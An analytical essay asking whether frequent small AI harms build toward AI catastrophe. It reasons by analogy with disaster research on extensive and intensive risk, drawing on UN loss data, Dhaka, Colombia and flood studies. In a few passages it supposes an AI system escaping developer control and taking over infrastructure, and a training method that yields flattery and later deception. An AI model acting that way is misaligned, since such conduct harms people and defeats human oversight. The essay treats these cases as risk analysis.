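# Do everyday AI harms build toward catastrophe, as extensive disaster risk does?

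## Extensive risk, intensive risk and the question about AI

Extensive risk is the risk of frequent small losses, and intensive risk is the risk of rare, severe disasters. Disaster researchers use the terms together because many places face both. In Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh, parts of the city flood in the rainy season, and large earthquakes can also strike. An earthquake in 1897 badly damaged the city when fewer than 100,000 people lived there. The population was around 15 million when UNISDR (2011), the United Nations disaster office, described the city.

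UNISDR traced flood risk and earthquake risk in Dhaka to the same building sites, although the two hazards have different causes. The ponds and wetlands around central Dhaka used to absorb floodwater. Private and public developers have drained many of them, filled them with sand and built housing there, even though the city's own plan restricts it. This makes the seasonal floods worse. In an earthquake, the wet sand can also liquefy, so that it no longer bears weight and the buildings on it sink or fall. UNISDR therefore treats worsening floods in Dhaka as a sign of growing earthquake risk.

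Some disaster researchers generalize from cases like this one, arguing that small losses wear down a society's ability to withstand a shock and show where large disasters are forming. AI systems already do limited, frequent harm, and many researchers fear that they will one day cause mass death. This raises a similar question about whether the risk of catastrophe would fall if governments and companies reduced the frequent harms. The risk might also stay the same, or even rise if the effort were diverted from work on preventing catastrophe.

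### Terms and thresholds

UNDRR's *Extensive disaster risk* (2017), a glossary entry from the same UN office, since renamed, covers frequent, low-severity hazardous events, mostly local ones such as floods, landslides, storms and drought. UNDRR's *Intensive disaster risk* (2017) covers high-severity disasters of medium to low frequency, mostly from major hazards such as strong earthquakes or large volcanic eruptions. The entry places this risk mainly in big or crowded cities that are also highly vulnerable.

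Four more terms recur in this literature. In Dhaka, the hazard is ground shaking. Exposure is the number of people and the value of the property within its reach. Vulnerability is how easily they come to harm, which in the old town depends a lot on the crowded buildings of unreinforced brick. Resilience is the city's capacity to absorb the loss and recover. Researchers often write risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. This function is closer to a list of places to intervene, and Cooke, in an introduction to disaster research for forecasters and effective altruists, warns against reading it as an equation to fill with numbers.

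A disaster's death toll depends on more than the strength of the hazard, as two earthquakes in early 2010 show. Haiti's killed 222,517 people, according to the figure UNISDR used, though some estimates are as low as 40,000. Chile's, a month later, released about five hundred times as much energy and killed 486. Even on the low estimate, the weaker earthquake killed some eighty times as many people. UNISDR attributes the difference to fewer people being within reach of the Chilean earthquake, and to Chile being richer, better governed and used to earthquakes.

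Vulnerability can also fall for one hazard and stay high for another. Bangladesh built cyclone shelters, and the death toll from its severe cyclones fell from an estimated 300,000 in 1970 to about 4,000 in 2007. According to UNISDR, none of this capacity has addressed the earthquake risk in Dhaka. Society's resilience to AI may likewise vary by hazard, so describing it as a single quantity could be misleading.

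UN reports have used three different thresholds to separate extensive from intensive losses. In 2009 a local loss report counted as intensive if it recorded at least 50 deaths or 500 destroyed houses, and in 2011 if it recorded at least 25 deaths or 600 destroyed houses. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) set the threshold at 30 deaths or 600 houses. PreventionWeb's *Intensive and extensive risk*, an explainer on the UN office's website, still gives those figures but adds that any threshold is arbitrary. For example, a mudslide in the Costa Rican settlement of Calle Lajas in November 2010 killed 23 people and destroyed 25 houses, which made it an extensive loss under the 2011 rule, though two more deaths would have made it intensive.

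The thresholds have a statistical purpose. De la Fuente, Revi and colleagues, in *Deconstructing disaster*, a chapter of the 2009 UN report, looked for the cut-off at which the fewest reports held the largest share of the deaths and destroyed houses. Excluding those extreme cases makes trends in the remaining reports visible. For example, one volcanic eruption in 1985 accounts for more than two thirds of Colombia's recorded disaster deaths since 1970, and including it would hide any trend in the other deaths.

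The idea of extensive risk grew out of a gap in disaster records. EM-DAT, the main international disaster database, includes an event only if it kills ten people, affects a hundred, or leads to a state of emergency or a call for foreign aid. Satterthwaite, Dodman and Pelling recount in *Extensive Risk* that a network of Latin American researchers called La Red began to collect the losses that fell below this threshold. Their method, DesInventar, has no lower limit and records each loss by municipality. The United Nations' *2007 Global Review Disaster Risk Reduction* (2007) used the terms "extensive" and "intensive". From 2009 on, the UN's global assessment reports tied these terms to DesInventar records, at first from 12 countries and by 2015 from more than 80.

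Because DesInventar files losses by municipality, some of the "small" losses in its records are parts of large disasters. Serje (2010), in *Preliminary Extensive Risk Analysis for the Global Assessment Report*, gives the example of Hurricane Mitch, which struck Honduras in 1998. EM-DAT has one entry for it, while DesInventar has a long list of local entries, and most municipalities on that list reported no deaths. After the 1999 earthquake at Armenia in Colombia, eight municipalities had 98 per cent of the deaths, and the losses in 23 others, which shared the rest, were recorded as extensive. About half of all reports in Serje's sample concern a single municipality, so the overlap is only partial. Still, when small losses and large disasters occur in the same regions in DesInventar, some of that pattern may come from the filing system.

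### Everyday AI harm and AI catastrophe

An everyday AI harm is a frequent, small-scale harm caused by AI already in use. For example, a scammer might clone a woman's voice to trick her father out of his savings, or a hiring system might mark down applicants from one part of town week after week without anyone at the company noticing.

An AI catastrophe is harm from AI on the scale of mass death or the collapse of major institutions. For example, terrorists might use a model to design a pathogen that kills tens of millions of people, or a very capable system might escape its developers' control and take over the infrastructure that people depend on. Such a catastrophe is existential if humanity could not recover from it.

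The disaster vocabulary fits voice fraud better than it fits the biased hiring system. Satterthwaite and colleagues note that disaster databases count only losses with a discrete trigger, so they may include a flood that drowns one person but not an infection that kills a three-year-old. Chronic conditions such as bad sanitation fall outside "extensive risk", however many people they kill. Voice fraud is an event, like a small flood, while the biased hiring system is a condition, more like bad sanitation. Findings about small disasters therefore probably apply more readily to fraud than to bias.

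Disaster risk and AI risk also differ at the catastrophic end. PreventionWeb notes that analysts of intensive risk work largely from simulated losses, since most of the disasters in question have not happened yet. But a model for Dhaka can at least be calibrated on the 1897 earthquake, while AI has no past catastrophe to use.

It can also be unclear what would count as a catastrophe "from AI". Cooke imagines a chain in which a worsening climate, inequality and AI-powered misinformation drive a group of terrorists to release engineered pathogens at airports worldwide. Dysfunctional governments then fail to respond, and humanity dies out. Cooke reports that many researchers on global catastrophic risk would rather ask how much each factor contributes to the overall risk than whether this was extinction by synthetic biology. On that view, everyday AI harms could matter a good deal even in a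 catastrophe whose immediate cause was engineered pathogens.

### Four meanings of "build toward"

The claim that small harms build toward a large one can refer to at least four different relations between them. The distinction matters in practice because the relation determines what happens to the large risk when someone prevents the small harm.

Under summation, small losses add up to a large total without causing any large event. PreventionWeb cites a study of Colombia in which small events had a higher accumulated cost than the great disasters. Thousands of AI frauds could likewise cost more than one spectacular failure. Avoiding those losses is a good reason to prevent the frauds, even though doing so would not change the risk of a large event. A fair part of the UN's case for taking extensive risk seriously rests on accumulated losses like these and does not depend on any link to large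 disasters.

The erosion claim is that small losses reduce resilience, which causes a later shock to do more damage. A family that repairs its house after every flood may have no savings left when a cyclone destroys the roof. De la Fuente and colleagues found that poor households have more trouble absorbing and recovering from losses, and that disasters, including small ones, lower incomes and increase poverty. UNISDR suggests that countries may face "resilience traps", in which losses slow development and slow development leaves a country less able to bear the next loss. AI harms might do something similar by reducing trust. People who have had a dozen calls from cloned voices may hang up on a real emergency warning.

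If small harms erode people's ability to cope with a large event, preventing them makes that event less damaging, though generally no less likely. The size of the benefit depends partly on how often the small harms occur. A family that needs three years to recover from a flood falls further behind if floods come every year, but hardly at all if they come every ten years. The benefit also depends on whether the small losses use up what people will need in the large event. Savings, for example, help a family rebuild after an earthquake but do not keep the ceiling from falling during it.

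Dhaka is a case of shared cause. Building on wetlands increases both the small losses from flooding and the risk of large losses in an earthquake, and the flooding is a sign of the earthquake risk without causing it. If the city installed pumps good enough to keep every street dry, the sand under the new districts would be as ready to liquefy as before, and the city would have lost a visible warning. If it stopped building on wetlands instead, both risks would grow more slowly. Preventing the small losses here reduces the large risk only if the measure acts on the shared cause. UNISDR is inconsistent about this relationship. In one passage it has flood risk "contribute to" earthquake risk in Dhaka, and in another it calls flooding an indicator, which better fits the conditions it describes there.

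The same trap could arise with AI. Suppose a training method rewards models for pleasing whoever grades their answers, and this produces flattery in today's chatbots and could produce serious deception in a far more capable system. A filter that deletes flattering phrases would make the chatbots less annoying but wouldn't change the training that could lead to deception.

In escalation, a single small event spreads until it becomes a large one. In the summer of 2010, Russia's hottest in 130 years of records, most of the wildfires began on farmland and around villages. They went on to burn about 800,000 hectares and covered Moscow in smoke for weeks. Cooke gives the example of an earthquake that knocks down a village's only granary and causes a famine. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the design of some technical systems makes them prone to escalation. In his Normal Accident Theory,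 as Cooke summarises it, one malfunction can set off a chain of further malfunctions when each part of a system affects many others and there is little slack between them. Automated trading programs that react to one another's mistakes within milliseconds would be an AI example.

Escalation is the relation on which preventing small harms helps most directly, and the arithmetic is simple. If there are $N$ small events a year and each has a chance $p$ of growing into a large one, the expected number of large events is

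$$N \times p.$$

If there are 1,000 small fires a year and each has a 1 in 500 chance of becoming large, there will be two large fires a year on average. Preventing 100 of the small fires lowers that average to 1.8. Reducing $p$ by a tenth, for example with a firebreak, has the same effect but leaves the number of small fires unchanged. This assumes that the prevented fires are as likely to spread as the rest. If only fires in dry peat spread, preventing 100 kitchen fires would not reduce the number of large fires.

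### The argument from disasters to AI

The summary of UNISDR's *2011 Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction* (2011) states that "The extensive risk of today can become the intensive risk of tomorrow," but the text beneath limits this to risk that accumulates in places exposed to major hazards. In the UN's own examples, the accumulating risk consists mostly of people and weak buildings on dangerous ground. The 2007 review describes settlements spreading into thinly populated, seismically active areas. Satterthwaite and colleagues describe informal settlements growing on flood-prone land, where small floods come first and a large one may follow. In these cases, small and large losses mainly share a cause, so the line supports preventing small losses, as such, less strongly than it seems to.

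Carried over to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. Small, frequent disasters erode resilience, or they reveal causes that they share with large disasters.
2. Everyday AI harms do the same: they erode the resilience that society would need in an AI catastrophe, or they reveal causes that they share with one.
3. So reducing everyday AI harms reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on which side of the "or" is true. If everyday harms erode resilience, reducing them lowers catastrophic risk, at least in the sense that the same event would do less damage. If they only reveal a shared cause, the argument needs the further premise that the measures people take against everyday harms act on that cause. In practice, many may be more like pumps, which remove floodwater, than like a ban on building where it floods. The conclusion also doesn't establish how much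 the risk would fall. A measure could lower catastrophic risk slightly and still be a poor use of a safety team's year if the team would have achieved more by working on the catastrophe directly.

Premise 2 rests on premise 1 only by analogy. Floods and earthquakes strike the same houses, but flood data cannot show whether voice fraud and an AI system beyond human control would strain the same defences, which requires evidence about AI.

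There are also disasters in which resilience hardly matters. According to PreventionWeb, exposure shapes the risk from extreme events such as tsunamis more than vulnerability does. An earthquake in 1746 killed about 1,000 of Lima's 50,000 inhabitants. The tsunami that followed hit the nearby port of Callao, where only a handful of the 6,000 people survived. Better savings would not have helped them. If a hostile superintelligent system would overwhelm humanity as that wave overwhelmed Callao, the erosion of resilience by everyday harms would make little difference to the outcome.

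Cooke answers that even if everyone would be exposed to such a system once it existed, nobody is exposed to it now. Somebody has to build it first, and each step towards building it is a chance to intervene. Everyday harms could then matter early on, by weakening the regulators, courts or public trust that might have stopped the project. The accumulative hypothesis holds that many smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes it to collapse, and on that view this early damage is most of the danger.

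Premise 1 is in a better position than premise 2, because decades of local loss reports exist to test it against.

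## What records of small disasters show about large ones

### How the losses divide

UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2011* sorted 195,558 local loss reports from 21 countries and states into extensive and intensive losses. The reports span about 40 years and cover places where more than 850 million people lived. Extensive losses made up 99.1 per cent of the reports but only 9.6 per cent of the deaths and 20 per cent of the destroyed houses.

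| Type of loss | Reports | Deaths | Houses destroyed | Houses damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive, weather | 188,236 | 59,911 | 1,096,891 | 5,674,114 |
| Extensive, geological | 5,565 | 2,861 | 104,451 | 431,613 |
| Intensive, weather | 1,293 | 182,723 | 3,079,749 | 3,806,413 |
| Intensive, geological | 464 | 408,303 | 1,717,405 | 1,410,417 |

Intensive reports averaged 336 deaths each, while extensive reports averaged about one death for every three reports. Part of this gap comes from the sorting rule, which classed any report with at least 25 deaths or 600 destroyed houses as intensive. Extensive reports accounted for a much larger share of the harms that the rule did not use, including 53.9 per cent of damaged houses, 83.1 per cent of injuries and 55.2 per cent of damage to health facilities.

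The share of deaths caused by small disasters also depends heavily on which catastrophes the records happen to include. According to UNISDR, 0.26 per cent of the disasters in EM-DAT, the international database, caused 78.2 per cent of the deaths between 1975 and 2008. Extensive disasters caused 9.6 per cent of deaths in the 21 countries and states, which did not include Haiti. Adding Haiti's 2010 earthquake, at the death toll UNISDR used, would lower that share to about 7 per cent, although the small disasters would be the same. The record of AI harms contains no catastrophe, so everyday harms make up all of the damage so far. That would be true whether the risk of a catastrophe were tiny or large.

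UNISDR repeated the analysis for 85 countries and states in its 2015 report. Extensive losses again made up 99.1 per cent of the reports, but this time accounted for 14 per cent of the deaths and more than 45 per cent of the economic loss. The higher share of deaths doesn't show that small disasters had become deadlier relative to large ones, because the threshold had risen from 25 to 30 deaths and the number of countries had quadrupled.

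UNISDR also found that deaths in extensive disasters had risen almost fourfold since 1990 in countries with consistent data. The trend is statistically significant, but some of it may come from better record-keeping. For cyclones, satellite data provide a way to check. The number of cyclone disasters in EM-DAT almost tripled, from about 22 a year in the 1970s to 63 in the 2000s, but the satellite data show cyclones hitting countries about as often as before. UNISDR concluded that most of the apparent increase came from better reporting.

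The UN office's estimates of the economic share vary a good deal. PreventionWeb now attributes 68.5 per cent of all reported economic losses to extensive events, but does not give the period or countries this figure covers. An earlier version of the page, last updated in February 2026, gave a figure of at least 42 per cent, for low- and middle-income countries only. The difference could reflect new data, a different set of countries or a different way of counting. Still, all these figures support summation, the claim that small losses add up to a large total.

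### The figure for flood deaths

One statistic on the same page seems to contradict the rest. PreventionWeb states that extensive floods caused about 70 per cent of flood deaths in 30 countries between 1976 and 2016, although extensive disasters of all kinds caused only 14 per cent of deaths in the 2015 data. These extensive floods killed 40 people each on average, but under the UN's threshold of 30 deaths, a flood that killed 40 people in one municipality would be intensive.

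The figure apparently comes from *Intensive Versus Extensive Events?* by Chen, Shi and colleagues (2020), which covers the same number of countries over the same years. They classified floods by how often a death toll of a given size recurs, rather than by a fixed number of deaths. In a populous country, a flood that kills 40 people may come every year or two, so it counts as frequent there. Their data also came from EM-DAT, which has a single entry for a flood that DesInventar might split into ten extensive losses.

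The difference in method explains the average of 40 deaths, but the 70 per cent is probably a mistake. Chen and colleagues report that in 70 per cent of the countries, total deaths from extensive floods exceeded half of the deaths from intensive floods. The number is a share of countries, and PreventionWeb seems to have turned it into a share of deaths. If $E$ stands for the deaths from extensive floods and $I$ for those from intensive floods, the finding for these 21 countries is

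$$E > \tfrac{1}{2} I, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{E}{E+I} > \frac{1}{3}.$$

Extensive floods caused more than a third of flood deaths in 21 of the 30 countries. That is a much weaker claim than 70 per cent of all deaths, and it fits the paper's conclusion that the two totals are comparable in the long run.

Chen and colleagues also estimated how many deaths each increase in flood protection would prevent. In 80 per cent of the countries, the benefit was greatest for protection against losses that recur every two or five years, and it shrank as protection rose. This is a strong argument for dealing with frequent floods if the aim is to reduce total deaths, but it doesn't show that a country protected against frequent floods would lose fewer people in a rare one.

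### Erosion in Madagascar and Colombia

A family can lose a lot over the years and still be able to rebuild each time, so large total losses do not establish that resilience is eroding. UNISDR's 2015 report describes how small losses could erode resilience in poor areas with few health clinics. Flooded households there are more vulnerable because they have little access to care, and people in bad health recover less well from losses. If a flood also wrecks the clinic, the next flood does more harm.

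UNISDR also compares disaster losses with public investment. In Madagascar, average annual losses since 2001 equalled about 75 per cent of annual public investment. The figure was almost 60 per cent in El Salvador and more than 40 per cent in Vanuatu. These losses come from disasters of every size, so the comparison doesn't show how much small ones contributed. A few severe cyclones could account for much of Madagascar's total.

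Measuring losses against public investment also makes them look larger than measuring them against the whole economy would. According to UNISDR, public investment is typically 3 to 15 per cent of GDP in low- and middle-income countries. If Madagascar is in that range, its losses were between 2 and 11 per cent of GDP a year, which is still a heavy burden for a poor country. But many disaster losses fall on private houses and crops, so a loss equal to 75 per cent of public investment does not mean that the government had 75 per cent less to invest. The comparison also does not show whether these losses made later disasters more damaging.

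A calculation about the world's poor has a similar weakness. UNISDR estimated that counting small disasters would raise global losses for 2012 from EM-DAT's US$157 billion to about US$250 billion, or a little over $35 per person. It then calculated that this was almost 8 per cent of the income of people living on less than $1.25 a day. But $35 is an average over everyone on Earth, including people with expensive houses. The poorest own much less that a flood could destroy, so their average loss in dollars is probably lower, even if each dollar lost hurts them more.

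The Colombian evidence is more detailed. *The Economic and Social Effects of Small Disasters*, by Marulanda, Cardona and Barbat, uses DesInventar to add up the losses from small and moderate disasters between 1971 and 2002. DesInventar has more than 19,000 events for that period, while EM-DAT has 97. The paper compares the total with the losses from two of the country's worst disasters, the eruption of the Nevado del Ruiz volcano and an earthquake in the department of Quindío.

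| | Eruption, 1985 | Earthquake, 1999 | Small disasters, 1971–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 24,442 | 1,862 | 9,475 |
| People affected | 232,546 | 160,336 | 1,745,531 |
| Houses destroyed | 5,402 | 35,949 | 93,160 |
| Estimated loss (US$ million) | 246 | 1,591 | 1,653 |

The small disasters cost more than either large one, though less than the two together. Their estimated cost is too low in that it covers only houses and crops, leaving out roads, bridges and businesses. But Marulanda and colleagues warn that the crop losses, about two thirds of the total, may be too high. They also removed only the extreme local losses from the database, so the milder effects of large disasters in outlying municipalities are still counted in the small-disaster total.

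Marulanda and colleagues put Colombia's losses from small disasters over 32 years at 2.25 per cent of its 2002 GDP, or about 0.07 per cent of that GDP per year. They accept that such losses hardly matter to the national economy, but argue that the damage is local, because most of the people affected were poor, received no government help to recover and lost their livelihoods repeatedly. If small disasters eroded resilience in Colombia, they probably did so in particular households and towns, where national totals cannot show it.

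A later paper, *Small and Frequent Disasters due to Climate Variability and Change* (Marulanda, Cardona and Barbat, 2008), comes closer to a claim about particular towns. It reports that many municipalities had not recovered from one event when another struck, which is what we would expect to see if erosion were happening. But the paper takes this point from earlier UN work and does not follow any municipality over time.

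The same paper treats the growth in small-disaster losses as a sign that poor communities were coping less well than before. More frequent hazards or more houses in dangerous places could also explain the growth, and Marulanda and colleagues mention both. The deaths don't fit declining resilience very well either. The earlier Colombian paper reports that small disasters killed 3,812 people in the 1980s and 2,394 in the 1990s, even though the database has more events for the 1990s. But a community can become poorer while fewer of its members die, so the fall in deaths is evidence against only one version of the erosion claim.

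Household studies give some support to part of the mechanism. After Hurricane Mitch struck Honduras in 1998, poorer households lost a larger share of their assets than richer ones and had much more trouble recovering, according to studies that UNISDR cites. So a disaster can leave poor families weaker for some time. But Mitch was a large disaster, and the studies covered its aftermath. To test whether small losses weaken families before a large one, researchers would have to follow them through a series of minor floods and then a major shock. Neither the UN reports nor the Colombian papers do this.

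### Dhaka and the case for shared causes

Colombia's small disasters were mostly landslides, floods, storms and similar events, while the four large disasters that Marulanda and colleagues describe as dominating the country's recent history were three earthquakes and a volcanic eruption. Their statement that small disasters have the same origins and causes as large ones therefore can't be literally true of Colombia. The international pattern is similar. In UNISDR's 2011 figures, weather caused 97 per cent of the extensive loss reports, but geological hazards caused 69 per cent of the deaths in intensive disasters.

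The claim is more plausible if it refers to exposure and vulnerability. The same people may live on unstable slopes, in weak buildings, under a local government that doesn't enforce its planning rules. Both floods and earthquakes would do more damage to them, even though floods don't cause earthquakes.

UNISDR argued in its 2011 report that extensive losses reveal bad planning and environmental damage while they are happening, and so show where new hotspots of intensive risk are forming. It gave the example of Dhaka, where building on drained wetlands increases both flooding and earthquake risk.

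UNISDR reproduces satellite images of West Dhaka from 1996 and 2009 next to a map of soil conditions. The images show ponds and channels shrinking or disappearing in an area prone to liquefaction. Someone who noticed flood reports increasing in such an area would have reason to check its soil and buildings, even without knowing anything about the nearest fault.

Flooding would reveal only part of the earthquake risk, however. It wouldn't show how strong an earthquake could be or how likely one is. The Global Earthquake Model's *First Interim Substantive Report* (2023), a study of earthquake risk in Bangladesh, maps sections of the nearby plate boundary that have not ruptured in the historic past but could. Floods also reveal little about how a building would behave when shaken. Much of the country's recent construction is highly vulnerable to earthquakes, according to the Global Earthquake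 Model, and UNISDR says many modern concrete buildings in Dhaka are weak because of faulty design, bad materials and poor workmanship. Such a building may stand through years of floods without anyone noticing its weakness. An analyst who relied on flood reports might also overlook the old town, where the crowded brick buildings are dangerous whether or not the streets flood.

The evidence from Dhaka is also a forecast. Soil maps and engineering give good reasons to expect heavy earthquake damage in the new districts, but UNISDR does not present a case in which a destructive earthquake struck districts where flood losses had already risen. The example shows how flood losses and earthquake damage could share a cause, but not how often they do.

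A warning sign is also of little use if the authorities don't act on it. A scientific study had identified the landslide risk at Calle Lajas in Costa Rica before the 2010 mudslide there. According to UNISDR, the local authorities could not deal with the risk because planning and enforcement were weak, many public bodies shared responsibility and many households resisted relocation. Flood reports would be an even less direct warning of earthquake risk than that study was of landslide risk.

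### Where small and large risks diverge

Some places have many small losses but little risk of a major disaster. UNISDR notes that every municipal area in Panama reports extensive losses, although the country lies south of the Caribbean hurricane belt and has few earthquakes. The presence of small losses therefore doesn't by itself show that large ones are likely. A rapid increase in small losses might be a better warning, and this is closer to what UNISDR describes in Dhaka.

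UNISDR mapped deaths from extensive and intensive disasters in Indonesia by district for 1990 to 2013, and found that the two had very different geographic patterns. This counts against the idea that small losses show where large disasters will strike. The patterns differed even though, as section 1 explained, DesInventar can record the outer effects of a large disaster as small losses, which should make the two maps look more alike.

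But the Indonesian maps compare past losses, which are a poor guide to the risk of very rare events. They cover 24 years, and a district may go for centuries between major earthquakes. The period includes the 2004 tsunami, which devastated Aceh, so the map of intensive deaths partly reflects where it struck. Another district with many small losses might face an equally serious disaster that has not happened yet.

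PreventionWeb describes extensive risk as "not simply a minor version of intensive risk" because it has its own pattern of causes and losses. Poverty and inequality are central to extensive risk, while intensive risk depends more on whether people live near a fault or in the path of cyclones. PreventionWeb adds that poverty and inequality affect intensive risk too.

Research on tropical cyclones gives a rough idea of how this overlap changes with the strength of the hazard. UNISDR reports a statistical model of the risk of death that used the number of people exposed and, as a proxy for vulnerability, GDP per capita. For Category 1 storms, the weakest on the scale, vulnerability accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in risk and exposure for 9 per cent. The two had roughly equal weight for Category 2 and 3 storms. For Category 4 storms, vulnerability accounted for 37.1 per cent and exposure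 for 62.9 per cent.

The percentages for each category add up to 100, so they seem to divide up only the variation that the model explains, and they don't show how much of the real variation in deaths it misses. GDP per capita is also a crude measure of vulnerability, since two equally rich countries may have very different building codes and warning systems. Still, if the pattern is right, making people less vulnerable would account for most of any reduction in deaths from weak cyclones and a smaller share for strong ones.

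Vulnerability still matters in severe storms. UNISDR notes that good disaster management limited the deaths from Cyclone Yasi, a Category 5 storm that hit Australia in 2011. But protection against stronger storms can be much more expensive. The Cayman Islands' building rules require buildings to withstand a Category 3 cyclone, and according to UNISDR, raising the standard to Category 4 or 5 would increase building costs exponentially. So a measure that addresses a cause shared by small and large disasters may still be too weak for the large ones.

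Large and small disasters also show different trends. In UNISDR's model of major floods and cyclones, the risk of death relative to population in East Asia and the Pacific fell by about two thirds between 1980 and 2010. Recorded deaths in extensive disasters rose almost fourfold after 1990 in the countries with consistent data. UNISDR explains in its 2015 report that some countries had improved their disaster management, which saved lives in large disasters, without dealing with the underlying causes of risk. A cyclone shelter, for example, can save thousands of people from a storm, but it doesn't fix the drains that flood their homes every year.

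Regulation and investment in richer countries have reduced extensive losses, according to PreventionWeb, but the growing value of property in hazard-prone areas has raised intensive risk, partly because flood protection can attract new building.

These trends are not strictly comparable. The figures for East Asia are modelled risks, while those for extensive disasters are recorded deaths from a different set of countries, and in rich countries the concern is mostly property losses. But the trends do indicate that a country can make large disasters less deadly while its small ones get worse, or reduce its small losses while the potential for a large one grows.

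### The missing test

None of the UN reports or Colombian papers shows that small losses come before large ones in the same place more often than they would by chance. UNISDR supports its claim about hotspots with the example of Dhaka and an account of how cities create risk. The Colombian papers compare totals for the whole country. Marulanda and colleagues propose an index of how evenly small losses are spread among municipalities, and suggest that local versions could identify hotspots of vulnerability, but they do not check whether later large disasters did more damage in those hotspots.

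Researchers could use DesInventar for a basic test of whether small losses warn of large disasters, at least in countries with several decades of records. Suppose a country has 1,000 municipalities, 200 of which report unusually many small losses, and 10 municipalities suffer a large disaster over the next 20 years. If small losses and large disasters were unrelated, about 2 of those 10 would be among the 200. Finding 6 would suggest that small losses do give warning.

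The pattern might also just reflect where people live. If the 200 municipalities contained 60 per cent of the population, we would expect about 6 out of 10, because a disaster counts as large only if people are nearby. Researchers would therefore have to compare municipalities of similar size that face similar hazards, and also exclude the outlying effects of earlier large disasters.

Even a positive result would not show that the small losses caused any of the later damage, because bad planning could produce both, as in Dhaka. Chance differences in weather could help separate the two explanations. Two towns might be equally poor and badly built, but one happens to have five years of floods before an earthquake while the other stays dry. If the flooded town then suffers more deaths or takes longer to rebuild, the floods are a likely reason. If both fare equally badly, their shared weaknesses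 probably matter more than the floods.

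## Effects of experience and protection on later large disasters

Small disasters can also prepare people for larger ones. A town that floods five years in a row may use up its savings, but its residents learn which streets flood first, and its council may set up a warning system. But a town that prevents small floods may end up with more to lose in a large one. If either effect is strong, preventing small losses could leave people worse off when a catastrophe comes.

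### Learning from an earlier disaster

*Adaptation to flood risk* (Kreibich, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2017) examined how people learn from disasters by comparing eight pairs of floods, each pair in the same place. The second flood did much less damage in all eight, but the researchers had deliberately picked success stories to find out what had worked. The study can therefore suggest how people learn from a flood, but not how often they do. By the second flood, people generally knew more about the risk and were better prepared, and the emergency services were better organised. In some places, fewer people were within reach of the water. Mozambique, for example, had fewer settlements in flood-prone areas after a flood in 2000, and the second flood there killed 83 per cent fewer people.

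A later study also included pairs in which things got worse. In *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management*, Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues (2022) compared 26 pairs of floods and 19 pairs of droughts, with the events in each pair 16 years apart on average. For each pair they scored the change in hazard, exposure, vulnerability and damage on a five-point scale, from a large decrease to a large increase. Damage included financial losses, deaths (for floods only) and effects such as disrupted traffic. The co-authors supplied the cases and helped check the scores, so the pairs are not a random sample and the scores involve some judgement.

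Vulnerability fell in 80 per cent of the 45 pairs of events, but damage fell in only 20 pairs. The outcome depended heavily on the strength of the second event.

| Second event compared with the first | Pairs | Less damage | About the same | More damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker or equally strong | 27 | 18 | 7 | 2 |
| Somewhat stronger | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Much stronger | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Some of the success in the first row is luck, because the second event was weaker in 10 of the 18 pairs with less damage. Jakarta's 2013 flood killed 38 people, compared with 79 in 2007, but it was also smaller. The other eight pairs are better evidence of learning, because the hazard was about as strong both times and vulnerability fell in every case. Exposure also fell in five of them, so lower vulnerability may not fully explain the reduced damage.

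In the seven pairs where the second event was much stronger, damage rose in six and fell in none. Local people had probably never experienced anything like the second events. In Malmö, Sweden, a flood after rain expected about once in 24 years cost €6 million. In 2014, rain expected about once in 135 years overwhelmed the city's sewers and caused about €66 million of damage. Cape Town added a dam to its water supply after the drought of 2003–2004 and made plans to limit demand. The drought that began in 2015 lasted four years instead of two, and the city's reserves fell almost to zero.

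Kreibich and colleagues give two reasons why learning fell short in such cases. Levees, sewers and reservoirs work up to a design limit and may be of little use beyond it. Governments also tend to act after a disaster rather than before one, partly because people judge what is likely from their own experience. A family whose house has flooded knee-deep may move its fuse box to waist height, which won't help if the water reaches the ceiling.

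These results do not rule out an effect of learning. They compare the second event with the first, and a much stronger drought would be expected to do more damage even if people had learned from the first. Cape Town might have run out of water without its new dam.

Many of the first events were also large. The Danube flood of 2002, for example, cost about €4 billion. So the two studies mostly show what people learn from one serious disaster about another. The seven pairs with a much stronger second event come closest to a small disaster followed by a large one, and in those pairs learning did not keep damage from rising. But seven cases are too few to support a general rule.

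In two places, the Danube catchment and Barcelona, a second event did less damage than the first despite being somewhat stronger. The Danube's peak flow at one gauge was about 30 per cent higher in 2013 than in 2002, but damage in Germany and Austria fell to €2.32 billion. Between the two floods, about €3.6 billion went into flood protection, warnings and other measures. The Barcelona case is less clear because the 45 mm of rain in 2018 fell over 21 hours, while the 38 mm in 1995 fell over 4 hours, and sewers usually cope better when rain is spread out.

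Lessons from a disaster can also fade. In the Italian case from the 2017 study, industry left the flooded area after the first flood, but residents moved in over the years. The second flood affected 86 per cent more people than the first, though it did less damage.

If small floods teach people to prepare, preventing them removes some of that experience, but people can also learn in other ways. In the Piura region of Peru, non-governmental organisations ran evacuation exercises and the weather service began issuing forecasts months ahead. A flood there killed 366 people in 1998, and another killed 159 in 2017, although more people were exposed the second time. The river's lower peak flow in 2017 probably explains part of the difference.

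### The levee effect

Besides depriving people of experience with small disasters, protection can increase the losses from a large one. A levee, or flood embankment, holds back water up to a certain height. Smaller floods stop, and the land behind the levee looks safe. People build houses and businesses there, and they prepare less as the years pass without a flood. When a flood overtops or breaks the levee, it reaches more people and property than it would have before the levee was built, and the residents are less ready for it. The American geographer Gilbert White argued in 1945 that levees could increase flood losses in this way.

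More recent models by Giuliano Di Baldassarre, Alberto Viglione and others add a feedback loop, which Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2020) describe in *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality*. New building behind a levee creates demand for a higher levee, which attracts more building. After several rounds, a large city may depend on levees that it struggles to maintain.

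The village of Char Jabbar in Bangladesh is an extreme case. According to Ferdous and colleagues, new levees in 1964 encouraged many people to settle there. In November 1970 a cyclone sent water over the levees, and about 6,000 people died. It is hard to say how many of those deaths to attribute to the levees, because the levees added to the death toll only if the people they attracted would have been safer elsewhere. The same cyclone killed far more people in other parts of Bangladesh, and some of the settlers might otherwise have lived on another exposed stretch of the coast.

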